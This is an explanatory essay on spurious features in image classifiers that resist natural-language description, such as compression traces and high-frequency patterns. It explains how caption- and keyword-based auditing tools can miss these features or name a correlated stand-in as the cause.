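# Spurious features that resist description in natural language

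## What it means for a spurious feature to resist description

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers collect a large set of correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. The procedure checks only the answers, so the finished classifier may depend on any property of the pictures that happens to go with the labels. Its makers never thought of some of these properties, and there are a few they could not put into words even if someone pointed at them. This is a problem because many of the newer tools for checking classifiers work through words.

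A feature is any function of the input whose value a classifier can use to predict the label. A computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers, so a feature can be anything computed from that grid, such as whether the picture shows an animal with horns, the share of green pixels, or how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not for a reason that holds where the classifier will be used. When a trained classifier relies on a spurious feature, that feature is a shortcut. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the two terms largely synonymous in the literature, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious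 feature that a given classifier ignores.

The usual example is grass. Most photographs of cows show grassland, so a program that detects grass will label most of them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Backgrounds still affect accuracy. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found that accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points when the object stood on a plain backdrop. When the object was painted out, six representative models still picked its exact label, out of a thousand options, 13.3% of the time on average.

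Grass has a name, though, and anyone who describes the photographs will probably use it. A language-based auditor, which searches for a classifier's faults through captions, keywords or text concepts, has a fair chance of finding it. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the words whose generated images most strongly activate a class, and *SpurLens* (2025) searches 32 candidate cues per class proposed by GPT-4, so neither can return a cue that has no words to describe it.

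### Ways to resist description

A feature is captionable if an ordinary text description of the image is enough to recover its value. The description has to be ordinary because a list of every pixel's colour would contain every feature, but no auditor would learn anything by reading it.

Some features fail this test because people cannot perceive them, however long they look, and so cannot describe them. Geirhos and colleagues contrast cues like grass with high-frequency patterns, which are rapid changes between nearby pixels that can be almost invisible to the human eye. A tiny, computed change to the pixels can reverse what some of these patterns predict.

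Other features are visible, but language has no compact phrase for them. Most people can tell the bark of two trees apart at a glance but would struggle to explain the difference in words. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, report a similar case in image classifiers. Any picture is a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and they searched for small sets of these waves that were enough for a classifier to recognise a class. When they ran the search five times on small photographs of airplanes and displayed what the classifier had to work with, they saw strip-like patterns whose orientation differed from run to run. "Stripes" is an accurate but nearly useless description of such a picture, since plenty of things that are not airplanes have stripes too.

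Other spurious features have exact technical names, but people leave them out of captions. JPEG quality controls how much the file format compresses an image, and interpolation is the calculation that fills in pixels when software resizes one. Both take definite values, yet people just write "a brown cow in a field". Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that visual encoders, which convert images into lists of numbers, retain traces of such settings. A simple classifier can recover the settings from those lists, even where the visible difference is subtle or absent.

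These cases overlap. A mild change in JPEG quality is imperceptible to most people but has a name, and the name matters more for fixing the omission. A captioner is a machine that doesn't rely on human eyesight, so it could in principle measure the compression and include the result in the caption. A better captioner could therefore fix the omission of anything that has a name, whether or not people can see it. It could do much less about the stripes, where the problem is the vocabulary, and nothing about a pattern that nobody has seen or named.

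*Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 models that handle both pictures and text on animal images altered in 27 ways. The models recognised cartoons and sketches reasonably well but did badly on rotation and added noise, and larger models were hardly better. Further training on captions that stated the alteration did help, which suggests that much of the weakness came from what people leave out of captions. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) similarly finds that models of this type can represent blur, noise and compression but lose the information at the stage that aligns vision with language.

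More recent models do better but are still unreliable. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Kumar (2026) asked 18 of them to choose the type and severity of an image distortion from four options. The best scored 61.9%, where guessing would give 25%. On a subset of the questions, the majority vote of three people with imaging experience scored 65.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% on the mildest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest, and an unnoticed shortcut would most likely be mild. The test is easier than captioning in one respect, because the models knew the picture was distorted and had the right answer in front of them, whereas a captioner would have to mention the distortion unprompted. It is also harder in that it requires the exact severity, when an auditor might be satisfied with "compressed".

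Some features may also be too faint for a captioner to detect. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), JPEG compression below a model-specific threshold left the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged. This is weak evidence, because the questions were about the content of the pictures, and a model could detect the compression without mentioning it. But a captioner with such a detection limit would miss a faint trace however carefully it was instructed. That would matter for the caption-based auditor in *SPELUNKA* (2026), which gets the direction of a bias right as long as the captioner detects each entity better than chance.

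### Hard to describe and spurious are different properties

Whether a feature resists description depends on people and their language, but whether it is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. Grass is easy to describe, yet it is a spurious feature for recognizing cows. The fine texture of an animal's coat may be very hard to put into words and still be a good sign of the species wherever the animal is.

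An indescribable feature can also pass the usual test and still be spurious. Engineers normally test a classifier on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so any regularity in the collection appears in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the original test, so further testing on the same kind of picture cannot show which of them the network has learned.

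They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. A radiologist can see and name a metal token. If the hospitals had differed instead in the compression setting of their archives, the program would have failed in the same way, but nobody looking at the scans would have known why.

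Finding that a classifier uses an indescribable feature doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues found that classes with a strong frequency pattern did better than other classes on new test sets that preserved texture, but worse on cartoons, paintings and toys. The same reliance is harmless for one use and harmful for the other, so by the definition above it is spurious only for the second. (Wang and colleagues use "shortcut" more widely, for any small set of frequencies that a model relies on heavily, even if it never fails.) Ramos and colleagues report something similar for compression and camera settings, which can raise or lower accuracy depending on how they correlate with the labels.

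### Sufficient, necessary, used

Claims about how much a classifier "depends on" a feature often conflate three questions: whether the feature is sufficient for good accuracy, whether it is necessary, and whether the particular trained classifier uses it. The answers can differ widely, as they do for image backgrounds.

To test sufficiency, one removes everything except the feature, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone reached around 40 to 50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. This shows that the backgrounds in these photographs help predict the class, but not whether a classifier will use them when the object is also visible.

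Testing whether a feature is necessary requires the opposite experiment, which removes the feature, retrains the classifier, and measures how much accuracy is lost. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which they had pasted each object onto a random background, so that the background carried no information about the label. This classifier lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it beat the normally trained classifier by 17.3 percentage points on pictures with random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of images "require" the background, meaning that an ordinarily trained classifier gets them right as they stand and wrong once the background comes from a random class. That classifier needed the background because of how it had learned, and a different one might not have needed it.

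To test whether a trained classifier uses a feature, one can change that feature, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the classifier's answers change. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the right class or a random class, so both sets of images had the same cut-and-paste artifacts. Accuracy on the two sets differed by 13 to 22 percentage points for classifiers trained on the study's nine classes, and by 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet.

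Hermann and colleagues give good reason to run this last experiment rather than infer that a network uses a feature from how well the feature predicts the label. They trained networks on pictures of birds in which the bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed dropped much more steeply than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. They attribute this to availability, their term for how easily a network can extract a feature. In their artificial datasets, networks sometimes relied more on the less predictive of two features because it was easier to extract.

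### The retained share

Experiments on sufficiency come with different numbers of classes and different baselines, so it helps to put them on one scale. The retained share, R, does this:

R = (restricted accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Restricted accuracy is the accuracy on inputs that carry only part of the information, and chance is the accuracy of guessing. R is 0% if restricted accuracy is no better than chance and 100% if the restriction does not reduce accuracy.

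Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two equally common classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Out of 100 photographs, it recognises 80 and guesses at the other 20, which gives an accuracy of 90%. A second classifier, trained on blurred copies, recognises 60 and guesses at 40, which gives 80%. A third, which is given only the fine detail that the blur removed, recognises 50 and guesses at 50, which gives 75%.

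For the blurred copies, R = (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75%. For the fine detail, R = (75 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 62.5%. The shares add up to 137.5% because the signals overlap and the sum counts the overlap twice. If every photograph that is recognisable from one part is also recognisable from the whole, then the 60 recognisable from the blurred copy and the 50 recognisable from the fine detail are all among the 80 recognisable from the whole, so at least 30 are recognisable from each part alone.

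Although fine detail alone retains 62.5%, a classifier would lose only 25% without it, because blurred copies retain 75%. Neither number shows which signal the original classifier uses on the 30 shared photographs. Its accuracy would be 90% whether it used the coarse shapes for all of them or the fine detail for all of them. Distinguishing these cases would require pictures in which the two signals disagree.

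The same formula can be applied to the results of Xiao and colleagues. When trained on the nine classes, a ResNet-50, a standard network design, scored 96.3% on whole pictures, 43.6% on backgrounds alone and 75.6% on objects with random backgrounds. That makes R about 38% for the background and 76% for the object, or 114% together. The same design trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 96.2%, 17.8% and 76.3%, which gives 8% and 77%, a sum below 100%. Part of the shortfall is probably damage from the editing, since even pasting an object onto a background of the right class lowered this network's score to 82.3%.

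In both cases, the networks were trained on whole pictures and then tested on restricted ones. This differs from training a new classifier on the restricted inputs, and it can mislead in either direction. A network may do badly on a strange input that contains plenty of usable signal. It may also do suspiciously well. Wang and colleagues found a network that recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, and 94% after a filter had removed all but about 5% of the frequencies. Their measure includes only pictures of window screens, so a network that answered "window screen" to every picture filtered this way would score just as high.

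## How a language-based audit loses a feature

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bias-to-Text, a simple language-based auditor. It takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled pictures, and returns a list of words that might explain the classifier's errors. It works well for a feature like grass, but for one like JPEG compression it can fail at several steps and may return a plausible word for something else.

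### The steps of one audit

Bias-to-Text runs the classifier on the pictures of one class and collects the ones it misclassifies. A captioning model describes each one in a sentence, and a keyword extractor picks up to 20 common words or short phrases from these descriptions. If the class is "blond" and many of the errors are pictures of men, "man" will probably be on the list, but so will "hair" and "face", which fit nearly every picture in the class.

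To separate the useful words from the useless ones, Bias-to-Text scores each keyword with CLIP, an image-text encoder. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and its training pushes the lists for a picture and a matching phrase to be similar. The score of a keyword a is

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

sim(a, D) = the average of I(x) · T(a) over all pictures x in D

where I(x) and T(a) are CLIP's lists for the picture and the keyword, both scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is positive if the keyword fits the errors better than it fits the correctly classified pictures. (The published scores go up to 7.01, but this formula cannot give more than 2, so they are presumably multiplied by 100.)

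On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, "man" scored 1.22 for the class "blond" and "face" scored 0.06. The classifier was right on 38.2% of the blond pictures that matched "man", compared with 86.0% of all blond pictures. Kim and colleagues explicitly leave the final judgment to the user, who reads the list and decides what to do about it. Captioning about 20,000 pictures took half an hour on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took less than a minute.

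A language-based audit works well when the feature has a name. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, and the audit's keywords for misclassified waterbirds included "forest" and "bamboo". Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, slightly better than the 89.9% they got with the dataset's own group labels.

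### Where the feature drops out

This audit can miss a shortcut before captioning begins. If the audit pictures contain the same regularity as the training pictures, the shortcut leads to correct answers, and there are few errors to caption. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, raise this objection to an earlier tool that also started from misclassified pictures, and it applies equally to Bias-to-Text.

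Now suppose there are plenty of errors and heavy JPEG compression causes most of them. If the captions don't mention compression, it can't appear in the keyword list, so nobody considers it as an explanation. Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models. All five led to "man", "forest" and "beach", while less prominent keywords such as "rainforest" and "lake" came from only one. They suggest combining several captioners to get a more varied list. That should help with words that only some captioners use, but it would do little about compression if all of them learned from captions that leave it out. The problem is worse for specialised pictures. The default captioner described chest X-rays with phrases like "broken nose", and Kim and colleagues conclude that such domains need their own captioner.

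An engineer who suspected compression could add "heavily compressed" to the list by hand. The keyword would still need a high score, and a little algebra shows how it might fail to get one. The same T(a) appears in every term of both averages, so the formula simplifies to

s(a) = T(a) · (M_wrong − M_correct)

where M_wrong and M_correct are the average picture lists for the two groups. Visual encoders retain traces of compression, so compression may well push these averages apart. But the score measures the gap only in the direction of T(a). CLIP learned that direction from pictures paired with text, and if the text rarely mentioned compression, the phrase "heavily compressed" may point somewhere quite different from the shift that compression causes. An auditor could at least use the gap as a warning. Its length does not depend on any keyword, so a large gap that no keyword accounts for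 suggests that something unnamed separates the errors from the rest.

The person who reads the report also has to check it against the images. In a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, the word "cave" scored 1.83 for misclassified wardrobes, although none of the photographs showed a cave. The captioner had written "the cave is full of surprises" about a wardrobe in Tanzania. Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in low-income countries often stand in dark places that resemble caves. They could correct the description because the darkness was visible. If the captioner had misdescribed a compression pattern, looking at the photographs would probably not have helped them correct it.

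### An audit that names the wrong cause

So far the worst outcome has been an empty or confusing report. An audit can also return a clear answer that is wrong.

Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong. Of those 200, 160 are heavily compressed, compared with only 80 of the 800 it gets right. Because of where the pictures came from, 70% of the heavily compressed ones show indoor scenes, compared with 30% of the others. Indoor scenes have no effect of their own on the classifier.

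The number of indoor pictures among the errors is 0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 40 = 124, or 62%. Among the correct pictures it is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 720 = 272, or 34%. If the captions mention rooms and furniture but never compression, "indoor" is an obvious keyword for the errors, and the cause is missing from the list. The full breakdown, which the auditor does not have, looks like this:

| Pictures | Number | Errors | Error rate |
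| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed, indoor | 168 | 112 | 66.7% |
| Compressed, outdoor | 72 | 48 | 66.7% |
| Not compressed, indoor | 228 | 12 | 5.3% |
| Not compressed, outdoor | 532 | 28 | 5.3% |

Checking the keyword "indoor" against the classifier's errors makes it more convincing, because the classifier gets 31.3% of all indoor pictures wrong and 12.6% of outdoor ones. Kim and colleagues validate their score with much the same comparison. For waterbirds, the score has a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy on the pictures that match each keyword. "Indoor" would pass this test. It also counts as a bias by their definition, which requires only that pictures with the attribute are frequently misclassified. The keyword correctly describes where the classifier fails, but it is a mistake to read it as the reason for the failures.

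Adding "compressed" to the list might not help. Suppose that indoor pictures match the word "indoor" better than outdoor pictures do, by an average of d, and that compressed pictures match "compressed" better than the others do, by an average of c. If nothing else affects the matches, the scores are

s(indoor) = (0.62 − 0.34) × d = 0.28d

s(compressed) = (0.80 − 0.10) × c = 0.70c

The true cause scores higher only if c is more than 0.4 times d. CLIP is probably much better at recognising rooms than compression, so "indoor" could easily score higher even when the true cause is on the list.

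The Bias-to-Text results may include a real case of this. Kim and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies that had artificial snow or frost added, and looked for keywords associated with the classifier's errors. For snow, the top keyword was "snow falling", with a score of 3.05. For frost, the top three were "room", "glass" and "window", all below the cut-off of 1.0 that they use elsewhere, and "frost" was not among the ten keywords listed. They plausibly interpret "window" as a sign that frosted pictures look like scenes behind a window. But an engineer who had only the list, with "room" at the top, might conclude that the classifier has trouble with interiors. Snow and frost are also easy to see, and the published keywords do not cover blur or compression.

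### Why balancing the stand-in leaves the fault

An engineer who believes that indoor scenes are the problem will probably balance them, so that they are equally common in every class. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, automate most of this. They extract noun phrases from the captions of a whole dataset, group phrases with similar meanings, and treat each group as a feature that a picture either has or lacks. For every pair of features they calculate the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables:

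φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁. n₀. n.₁ n.₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of pictures with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one. The terms under the root are the total numbers of pictures with and without each feature. Some correlations, such as "teeth" with "smile", are harmless, so a person picks out the ones that look spurious. The method then changes how often training uses each picture until the spurious feature is equally common with and without the target.

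The audit works on features that the captions mention. A television classifier scored 72.6% on pictures with a chair and no television, its worst group, and reweighting raised the worst-group score to 84.2%.

Suppose the training data has two equally common classes, and 90% of class A and 10% of class B are heavily compressed. If 70% of the heavily compressed images and 30% of the others in each class show indoor scenes, then 66% of class A and 34% of class B are indoor scenes. The correlation between class and indoor scenes is φ = 0.32, which would stand out in a language-based audit, since Zhang and colleagues successfully treated a correlation of about 0.09 between eyeglasses and men. The correlation between class and compression is 0.80, but it never appears in the analysis because no caption mentions compression.

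If both classes are reweighted to be half indoor and half outdoor, the compressed share of class A becomes 87.4%, the average of 95.5% for its indoor pictures and 79.4% for its outdoor ones. For class B it becomes 12.6%. The correlation between class and compression drops only from 0.80 to 0.75. A classifier that used only compression would be right 87.4% of the time on the balanced data, down from 90%, so using compression helps almost as much in training as it did before.

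Repeating the audit after retraining gives some protection against this. When Kim and colleagues retrained the hair classifier to treat groups more evenly, "man" disappeared from its keywords. In the compression example, "indoor" would reappear, because the classifier would still fail on compressed pictures, most of which would be indoor scenes. The check is rough, however, since retraining for waterbirds lowered the score of "forest" only from 2.27 to 1.97, even though the background really was the cause.

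### Tools that change the steps

Zhang and colleagues' tool searches the whole dataset, so it can find a shortcut even if it has caused no errors. They acknowledge that the biases it finds "are limited to features included in textual descriptions". The tool's grouping step can also lose a feature that the captions do contain. When the similarity threshold was very loose, the groups for men and women merged into one for people, and the correlation between men and glasses vanished. A rare phrase like "a grainy photo" could be merged into "a photo" in the same way.

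*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) replaces captions with tags. An image tagger gives each training picture tags from a vocabulary of more than 4,000, and GPT-4o identifies those irrelevant to the class. For a picture of a dog, these might be "armchair", "pillow" and "red". An image-text encoder converts the irrelevant tags into a list of numbers, which a small extra layer uses to help predict the label during training. Where these tags already predict the label, the main classifier receives a weaker training signal, so it is less likely to learn those associations. The method discards the extra layer after training.

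The method requires no errors and no prior guess about the bias, and it can handle many biases at once. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it beat competing methods by 5.24% to 10.21% in accuracy. But if no tag describes compression, the extra layer gets little information about it, and the main classifier can still learn it. Most of the evaluation would not reveal this failure. For datasets other than the nine-class one, Sarridis and colleagues form their open-ended test groups from the tags the tool extracted, then report accuracy on the worst group. They also test known biases, such as gender and background, all of which have names.

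*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) at first seems more promising because it appears not to depend on what a captioner notices. It uses a small translator network to convert the classifier's own internal numbers into a form that a language model can use. The language model then writes 1,000 sentences for each picture, and the most frequent words serve as the explanation. For the fish class, "water" was more prominent than "fish".

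The weakness comes from how the translator was trained. Taghanaki and colleagues used 14 million captioned pictures and rewarded the translator for reproducing the captions. If the classifier's internal numbers record compression but the captions never mention it, the translator gets no reward for including it. One of their tests has the same weakness. They applied the method to an image generator's internal numbers, compared the resulting text with ordinary captions of the generated pictures, and took a similarity of 0.845 as evidence that the explanations were faithful. Explanations that left out everything captions leave out would do well on this test.

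### Asking and volunteering

If a feature changed throughout a dataset but every caption stayed the same, anything a program calculated from the captions would stay the same too, so even the most skilful analysis of them could not reveal the feature. This follows from the data processing inequality, I(F; g(T)) ≤ I(F; T), which means that the result of a calculation g on a text T cannot contain more information about a feature F than the text does.

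The captions in the compression example contain a little information about compression, because 42.4% of indoor pictures are compressed and only 11.9% of outdoor ones are. But the captions don't help anyone guess whether a picture is compressed. With or without them, the best strategy is to answer "no" every time, which is right for 76% of pictures. This weak association is still enough to put "indoor" in the audit's report.

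The limit applies to the text that the auditor has, so one remedy is to get different text. Bias-to-Text depends on what the captioner happens to mention, and captions often omit even ordinary objects. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 caption-derived features with the dataset's labels and found a correlation of only 0.545, with a confidence interval of 0.153 to 0.937. They attribute part of this to people describing what seems relevant or noticeable to them. Correlations between features were better preserved, at 0.781, since trends across a dataset can be detectable even if individual captions are incomplete. But the captions have to mention the feature sometimes. If they mentioned compression in 2% of the compressed pictures, it would appear in about three of the 200 captions of errors and would probably not make a list of 20 keywords.

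Asking a model directly whether each picture is heavily compressed is much more likely to reveal the compression feature. If the model answers "yes" for a share t of the compressed pictures and a share f of the others, "yes" is more common among the errors than among the correct pictures by 70 × (t − f) percentage points. This exceeds the 28-point difference for indoor scenes when t − f is above 0.4.

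Whether current models can do that depends on the strength of the compression. GPT-5.4's scores in the four-option test by Goyal and colleagues imply that it recognised about 18% of the mildest distortions and 64% of the strongest, assuming it guessed at random whenever it did not recognise the distortion. These figures are only a rough guide to t − f, because the test did not ask a yes-or-no question about compression. Direct questions would probably reveal heavy compression but could easily miss a mild trace.

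An audit also has to include the right questions. A fixed list about compression, blur, noise and resizing would be easy to use in every audit, but it would still miss patterns that have no name.

### Audits that show pictures instead of words

Some auditors avoid the vocabulary problem by showing people pictures of what a network responds to. Singla and Feizi start with an adversarially trained network, which was trained on deliberately altered pictures to stop relying on patterns that tiny changes can reverse. They examine the units in its second-to-last layer. The last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of these units' activity. A unit's importance for a class is its average activity on pictures that the network assigns to that class, multiplied by its weight for that class.

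For each of the five most important units, crowdworkers see the five pictures that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it even more. Five workers decide whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi label the feature spurious.

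This method can find features that have no good name, since a worker only has to see what the highlighted regions have in common. It also finds shortcuts that cause no errors. Singla and Feizi then test ordinary networks by adding noise to the regions. For drakes, noise in any of the spurious regions reduced accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any region of the bird reduced it by less than 5%. This test gives better evidence of what a classifier uses than a list of keywords does, although noise also makes the pictures unlike those the classifier normally sees.

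*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one. The study then ranked the pictures in each of these classes by how strongly the spurious features were present, and tested 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures in each class. Every network was less accurate on the lowest-ranked pictures, generally by 10 to 30%.

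Both studies search adversarially trained networks because these have features that people can interpret. In ordinary networks, as Singla and Feizi note, attempts to visualise a feature often produce changes too small for people to see. Adversarial training therefore removes many of the features people cannot read before any worker looks at a picture, but an ordinary classifier may still be using them.

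Wang, Moayeri and colleagues accept that a single network will miss some features, but argue that these are mainly adversarial patterns without meaning, which "arguably should be overlooked". Overlooking them is reasonable for their purpose of finding biases that people can understand and correct. But the resulting audit can't be used to estimate how much a classifier relies on features that resist description, because it leaves out many of those features.

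They also defend the use of a single network by showing that different networks are biased on the same classes. The differences in accuracy between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pictures had an average correlation of 0.69 across pairs of networks. But the features used to rank those pictures came from the readable network, so the correlation is good evidence that networks share the readable biases but provides little evidence about other biases.

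Compression would also be hard to detect in the later steps. It affects the whole image, so a heatmap cannot single it out, and none of the workers' three options covers a property of the whole image. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss signals with no particular location. Workers do not always agree even about visible things. Three workers thought one unit associated with the alpine ibex, a mountain goat, responded to the surroundings, such as the mountain, while two thought it responded to the animal.

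The workers judged five units for each class, out of 2,048 in the layer, all from a network trained to ignore many of the patterns that people cannot see. The 630 spurious features they found make up 12.6% of these pairs of class and unit, which cover the most important readable features and not everything a classifier relies on. There may well be spurious features in the 643 classes where the workers found none.

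## Textures and frequency patterns

Captions and crowdworkers can both miss a feature. Researchers can also look for one by removing part of every picture and seeing how a classifier does with the rest. They have often removed textures or fine detail, because a computer can do this without anyone describing them first.

### Splitting an image into frequencies

A picture can be described as a sum of waves, each a set of parallel light and dark bands with its own direction, spacing and strength. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture, so a wave that repeats twice has a low frequency and one that repeats a hundred times has a high one. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave, and its inverse adds the waves together to recover the picture.

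In a photograph of a zebra in front of a hazy hill, the slowest waves give a pale area above a darker one, with a grey smudge where the zebra is. Faster waves add the legs, the head and the broad stripes. The fastest add the hairs of the mane, the blades of grass and the sharpness of every outline. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, so the result looks like a blurred photograph. A high-pass filter keeps the fast ones, which leaves faint outlines and specks on flat grey.

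To build such a filter, one lays out the waves on a grid with the slowest in the centre and picks a radius r:

M(i, j) = 1 if the distance from (i, j) to the centre is at most r, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the waves' strengths by M gives the low-pass picture, and multiplying them by 1 − M gives the high-pass one. For a 32×32-pixel picture, the low-pass version keeps about 5% of the waves at a radius of 4 and about 44% at a radius of 12.

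Most of the energy in a natural photograph is in its low-frequency waves. Jo and Bengio (2017) explain in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. A photograph can therefore lose most of its waves, the high-frequency ones, and still look much the same.

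Texture and high frequency are different, although people often mention them together. A texture is a repeating surface pattern, and it can repeat at a low frequency, as a zebra's stripes do in close-up. A sharp outline is part of an object's shape, but representing it takes many high-frequency components.

### Early evidence from filtered pictures

Jo and Bengio suspected that networks learn superficial statistics of photographs, which training and test pictures share, and not what objects look like. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and made two altered copies. The low-pass copy kept roughly the slowest 37% of the waves. The other copy lost a random tenth of the waves, the same tenth in every picture. Both filters were mild enough that people could still recognise the objects. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and measured its errors on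 all three:

| Trained on | Errors on originals | Errors on low-pass copy | Errors on random copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass copy | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random copy | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on originals made more than four times as many errors once the fast waves were removed. A network trained without those waves did almost as well on low-pass pictures as the ordinary network did on originals, with a retained share of about 98%. The fast waves were therefore almost unnecessary for this task, but the ordinary network came to depend on them. Some of its extra errors may instead come from the faint ripples that an abrupt cutoff leaves around edges, which were also absent from its training pictures.

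Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that the network learned anything more abstract, and think it probably became robust only to these particular filters.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found pictures that a network labelled using detail people can barely see. In eight CIFAR-10 examples, the network correctly labelled the original and the high-pass version but mislabelled the low-pass version, which looks almost identical to the original. The researchers chose these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. In object detection, where a network has to find and name every object in a photograph, removing the high frequencies improved recognition of some objects in 1,684 of 5,000 photographs, for no reason that a person could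 see.

In another experiment, they trained one network on the low frequencies of images and another on the high frequencies, split at a radius of 12, and tested both on ordinary images. The first scored 75.2% and the second 10.0%, the level of chance. The second result doesn't show that high frequencies carry no usable signal, because ordinary images also contain strong low frequencies, which were absent from that network's training data. A fair test of whether high frequencies are sufficient would use high-pass images for both training and testing, as later work on telling datasets apart did.

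Networks seem to learn low-frequency patterns before high-frequency ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that their network learned to recognise many heavily blurred pictures in its first pass through the data, and they suggest that it picks up high-frequency patterns later to gain further accuracy. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that many studies have found this order, known as the frequency principle or spectral bias. If networks do learn in this order, one trained for longer to gain the last few points of accuracy may also rely more on detail that people can't see.

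### Texture against shape

The best-known experiment in this area concerns textures that people can see. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, are biased towards texture when trained on ImageNet. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of a different one, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, which a network with this bias could mistake for an elephant because of its wrinkly skin.

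Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the design in detail. It has 1,280 pictures in 16 classes, made from 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. The score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of pictures for which the network names the shape and nₜ the number for which it names the texture. Pictures for which it names neither drop out. A network that names the shape in 80% of the pictures and the texture in 20% therefore scores 0.8, and so does one that manages 8% and 2%. This matters because networks recognise very little in these pictures. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of them and the texture in 21% on average.

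Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise other objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object. The study's participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The objection about the background has some independent support. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. A network might favour a texture that fills the whole picture for the same reason.

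Kim, Lee and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. A score of 0.49 means that the network recognises good examples of each cue about equally well. The test therefore measures whether each cue is sufficient for recognition, not how much the network relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

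### Removing one cue at a time

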